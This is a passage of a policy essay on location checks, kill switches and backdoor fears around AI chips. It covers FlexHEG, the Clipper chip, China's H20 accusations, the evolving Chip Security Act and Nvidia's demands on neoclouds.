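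FlexHEG would rely on joint approval, with several major states signing each update. Like Apple's two-government rule for its list, this stops one government from acting alone, but it doesn't stop several governments from acting together on something their citizens would reject. Companies and users might not have a vote. Adding an independent court or a civil-society body to the signatories would help, though governments may not accept one.

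Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also suggest a "bill of rights" for chip owners, a set of small or harmless computations that a chip would always perform, even without a permit. This would limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious refusal. But the guarantee is dependable only if it is hard to change, which would also make any loophole hard to close.

Security updates create the same conflict. FlexHEG could require an update every three months, say, and block any chip that missed one. That would fix flaws quickly, but it would also give whoever controls the updates a way to stop every chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues think the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea is to use FlexHEG only to prove claims, with no forced updates. Owners would then be safe from new rules, but a dishonest owner could leave an old flaw unfixed and exploit it. Petrie and Aarne allow for different approval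 requirements for different kinds of update. A security fix might need fewer signatures than a new rule if reviewers could confirm it was only a fix.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argue that a version that only proves claims would give governments no coercive power they don't already have. That is true of the hardware, but a government can legally require owners to send the proofs, and a chipmaker can make sending them a condition of sale. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds already works much like this.

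## Backdoor accusations and the legal limits on chip controls

Chip owners have reason to worry about compulsory updates and conditions of sale, because both can give someone else control over their hardware. In the 1990s, the US government tried to get the public to adopt a chip with built-in government access. Both sides in the argument over AI chips still cite its failure.

### The Clipper chip

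In 1993 the government announced Clipper, an encryption chip for phones and similar equipment, developed by the National Security Agency. Buyers would get strong encryption, and the police would keep a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, U, which the government split into two parts, A and B, so that

U = A ⊕ B.

The symbol ⊕ means to compare two binary numbers digit by digit and write a 1 wherever they differ. Someone who has only A learns nothing about U, because B could be anything. One federal agency kept A and another kept B. During an encrypted call, the chip also sent a packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted with U. Police with legal authority to tap the call could get A and B from the agencies, combine them to get U, and use U to recover the call's key and decrypt the call.

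Splitting the key between two agencies stopped a single corrupt official from listening to calls, much as Apple's two-government rule was meant to stop a single government from adding to Apple's list. But both agencies belonged to the same executive branch, and a foreign buyer had little reason to trust either. A thief who copied both agencies' records could have decrypted calls from every Clipper phone. The encryption method was also secret, so most outside experts couldn't check it.

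In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep its encryption while shutting the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes encryption backdoors, wrongly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. The flaw is good evidence that a built-in control can fail at its own purpose, but it doesn't show that criminals got in.

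Clipper was officially voluntary, but the government encouraged its use by buying Clipper devices itself and making export licences for them easier to get. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and the government had given up on it by 1996. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that European and Asian firms advertised alternatives on privacy grounds and that American companies lost business, but it gives no figures.

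Clipper resembles client-side scanning more than it resembles a location check, because it gave outsiders the content of private communications. In a location check, the chip's signed reply to a ping contains no such content and gives nobody control of the chip. Renewable permits are more like Clipper, since whoever holds the regulator's signing keys can decide whether a chip works. Clipper is therefore a better warning about controls that depend on an outsider's key than about pings.

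### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that someone could track users through the chips or disable the chips remotely.

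Nvidia answered, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." No public evidence has contradicted it. Nvidia was being questioned about features that American politicians and researchers had only proposed, but the regulator's suspicion was understandable. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act two months before, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location checks on advanced chips. According to Transformer, the bill had apparently fuelled the Chinese concerns.

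Beijing also had its own reasons to publicise the accusation. CSIS notes that Beijing has used earlier American controls to justify large investments in Chinese chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. That doesn't make the accusation false, and neither Nvidia nor anyone else has a practical way to disprove it completely, because experts have missed traps hidden in code far shorter than a modern AI chip's design.

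In the same dispute, Nvidia distinguished hardware backdoors from "software features, controlled by the user", a phrase quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. This distinction is sensible because an owner who can refuse a feature has much less to fear from it. Fleet Intelligence clearly fit Nvidia's description of a software feature while it was optional. Now that Nvidia is making it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, the description no longer fully applies, though that doesn't make the tool a backdoor.

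### Whether a location check is a backdoor

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location pings need none of the three things Nvidia ruled out. The software would run separately from the chip's AI work and couldn't see models or data. It would use Nvidia's existing attestation channels, and a chip moved to another country would keep working as before.

This reply is convincing on kill switches and spyware, but the fund defines a backdoor too narrowly, as "hidden, undocumented system access". Clipper's access was public from the start and was still a backdoor, because officials had a reserved way in. A better test is whether anyone other than the owner gains the power to enter or control the machine. Pings give no one that power, so the fund is still right that they are not a backdoor.

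Its claim that the owner would control the software is harder to accept, because the check works only if owners face consequences for turning the software off.

Security critics object to any mandatory channel, even one that only reports location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that American military, government and business systems use the same chips, so a flaw in the location software might reveal where sensitive computers are. It also warns that older chips could keep their flaws after the rules had changed. CSIS reports a similar objection, that each connection a chip makes to an outside server gives attackers one more thing to exploit.

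The critics are right that added software always carries some risk. The fund's assurance that a software update would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities" doesn't cover vulnerabilities in the update itself. But data centres already run Nvidia drivers and management programs that have far more power over a chip than a program for answering pings would need, so the extra risk from pings is probably small. A remote off switch would be more dangerous, because a flaw in it could at worst shut down a hospital's computers, whereas a flaw in the ping program could at worst leak a chip's location.

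The Center for Cybersecurity Policy treats these two risks as one. It says manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, on the grounds that the Senate's version of the bill ordered a study of ways to alter smuggled chips. The bill didn't order a kill switch, though the study could lead to one.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft from July, lists four kinds of mechanism that would satisfy it:

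- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, if it can show that it keeps them under secure control;
- pings from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- other methods that the commerce secretary decides can verify a chip's location "with significant confidence".

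Audits and certificates add nothing to the chip, so the Act could take effect without any on-chip governance. But Rehman notes that the Commerce Department would choose among the options, and objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. Nuclear inspectors do make surprise visits, because advance notice would give an owner time to hide violations.

The July draft also contains the bar on kill switches. It states that nothing in the Act "shall be construed as directing" the commerce secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that undermine its cybersecurity. Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The draft also rules out reading the Act as requiring location hardware on the chip or as covering products that aren't marketed for AI data centres.

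The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause limits only what this Act orders. It doesn't prevent the government from seeking a kill switch under some other law, or a chipmaker from adding one by choice, and it doesn't mention spyware. Still, if the Commerce Department cited only this Act when demanding a kill switch, a chipmaker would have a strong case in court. iPhone owners in 2021 had no comparable protection, only Apple's promise to refuse governments' demands.

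The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said exporters needed confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that day. But *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, and the record of congressional actions reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* both give a count of 42–0, so the recorded vote was almost certainly unanimous.

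| | Bills of May 2025 | House draft of July 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanisms verify | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| When a company must report | When it has credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or that someone has tampered with it | The same | When a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs |
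| Deadline for studying further mechanisms | One year | Apparently two years | Two years |
| What follows if the secretary finds some appropriate | The secretary must require them | The secretary must require them | The secretary may require them |

Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines and calculates that improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act passes.

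The March version has a narrower requirement than the 2025 texts. A company would have to show that a chip isn't in a forbidden country, which is easier than showing where it is and reveals less about the owner. The change fits what IAPS found practical.

The reporting duty, however, became much broader. Under the 2025 texts, a company would have had to report when it had reason to suspect diversion or tampering. Under the March version, it would also have to report when it lacked proof that nothing had happened. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's assurance that companies would report only credible evidence fits the 2025 texts but not the March version.

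The difference could matter a lot to honest owners, because CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips abroad, and 5% of them, or 2,500, are still in boxes and can't answer pings. The 2025 texts would not have required the company to report them, but under the March version it might have to report all 2,500 unless the Commerce Department accepted an inventory instead. The bill leaves the details to the department, which could solve this with a well-written rule.

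### The study clauses

The Act's critics object most to its orders to study further mechanisms. The 2025 Senate bill directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to examine ways to verify a chip's workload and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Workload checks would cover what a chip computes as well as where it is. Modifying a chip's functions could mean slowing it down or disabling it.

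The early wording also let the study cover mechanisms for purposes other than preventing smuggling, including "any national security or foreign policy objective of the United States" that the secretary considered appropriate. If the secretary found a mechanism suitable, the department would have had to require it. Congress would have received a report but wouldn't have needed to vote again.

The provision went well beyond ordinary review because it gave permission in advance to expand the law's scope. A law that Congress passed to catch smugglers could have become the basis for workload checks unrelated to smuggling. The wording was broader than it needed to be, and American officials' use of the PATRIOT Act to collect phone records shows what a government can do with broad wording.

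Later versions are more restrained. The July draft from the U.S. House of Representatives appears to delete specific references to workload checks and modifying chips, and to replace much of the language about unauthorised use with the narrower word "diversion". It still lets the secretary study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use. It also adds incentives, such as faster licences for chips with the improved mechanisms. The March version changes "shall" to "may", which clearly allows the secretary to study a mechanism and then take no further action.

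The study also has safeguards that Apple's users never had, which would make it a poor way to add a secret function. The secretary would have to consult the public, estimate each method's cost and effect on performance, and consider whether it could introduce new vulnerabilities. The secretary would also have to assess how much smugglers would need to spend to defeat each method on a large scale. The report to Congress would be unclassified, though it could have a classified annex.

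The later study clauses are therefore closer to ordinary review, though they still let one official add requirements without a new vote. Congress could fix most of that by limiting the study to detecting diversion and requiring congressional approval for anything that reads a chip's workload or disables the chip.

A bigger expansion may come through a separate law. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America, which summarised his interview with MIT Technology Review, the bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip's licence would be checked before it could connect. Without official permission, the chip would be useless for most purposes, which is very close to what the July draft's kill-switch clause was meant to rule out. The clause couldn't prevent this, since Congress can pass another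 law. But Foster has announced his plan publicly and would need a majority to pass it, so opponents would have a chance to stop it, which they don't have when a secret list changes.

### The 2027 defence bill

Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 the Senate's version was set to include the Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to a news report reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection two days later. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

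*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. His approval was the last the measures needed from congressional leaders. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that negotiators expected to release the package within days. They had not yet published the final text, so it was uncertain whether the bar on kill switches or the broader reporting duty would survive.

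The companion measures are more restrictive than the Chip Security Act. One would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and the other would limit sales of chipmaking equipment. The ban would make location checks more important, because smuggling chips into China is more profitable when nobody can sell them there legally. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

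Nvidia's position on chip smuggling has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and US authorities are investigating another company over suspected smuggling, but these remain allegations.

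Foster says that Nvidia never put its private assurance about whether tracking is feasible in writing, and as a sponsor of the bill he has a stake in the answer. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already work on H100s. The remaining doubts are about scale. CSIS notes that the worldwide network of trusted servers doesn't exist yet, and estimates that it would need 100 to 500 servers, costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia could easily afford that, but coordinating the servers across many countries could be harder than paying for them.

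Nvidia has reportedly begun asking for information that no location check would provide. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must disclose who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. The report came less than two weeks after a US rule took effect that requires overseas data centres to have a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies with remote access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the scale that US export rules normally use, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

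The rule deals with the main weakness of pings, which can't show who is using a chip. It also exposes a gap in the legal limits, because the Chip Security Act's clauses apply to what the government may require under the Act, not to what Nvidia can demand in return for scarce chips. Nvidia learns more about other people's business from a customer list than from a chip's location, and it needed no new chip feature to ask for the list.

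### Whether foreign buyers trust the chips

A data centre in Malaysia that buys Nvidia chips has to trust Nvidia's firmware and the US government, which can pressure Nvidia. The US government has to trust reports from Nvidia, which profits from sales, and from buyers it may never have inspected. Nvidia has to hope that the US government won't later demand a feature that Nvidia has promised customers its chips don't have.

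Phone owners in 2021 had to trust Apple, the organisations that supplied its list and the governments that might interfere. Many could vote in elections for the government they feared, or sue it. The Malaysian company has no vote in the United States, and American officials have no duty to protect its interests. But the company is more likely than a phone owner to notice a change in the software, even if it can do less in response.

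As long as Nvidia's chips have no kill switch, the company can tell both Washington and its customers that it can't shut down a customer's data centre. Apple would have lost a similar defence against governments by building a scanner. Nvidia could still say this if it added location checks, but not if its chips required an operating licence like Foster's.

CSIS predicts that embedded controls will push buyers towards suppliers in Europe and Israel that seem more neutral. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter partly because of US control over its software. The parallel is suggestive, but rising costs and a wish for strategic independence also influenced those decisions. CSIS names no buyer of AI chips that has switched suppliers because of tracking, and no clear public case has emerged since.

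Nvidia's sales figures in China don't isolate the effect of backdoor fears, because American export bans and Beijing's support for its own chipmakers also push Chinese buyers away. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports that it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

Outside China, the evidence so far suggests that buyers will accept tracking. Rudometkin's company, which sells servers in Malaysia, is willing to install Fleet Intelligence if that helps it get chips. But Nvidia's chips are in short supply, and Transformer described Huawei in 2025 as still far behind American chipmakers in quality and scale. A buyer who agrees to tracking under those conditions may trust Nvidia or may have no good alternative. Clipper's few years on sale were a fairer test, because buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere without giving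 the government a key.

The July 2025 draft includes a response in case AI chip buyers find such an alternative. It would require the commerce secretary to compare American and foreign chips every year, and would let the secretary extend US export rules to foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. A buyer who left Nvidia to avoid tracking might then face the same requirement from another supplier. If untracked foreign chips still undermined the Act, the secretary could waive its requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.
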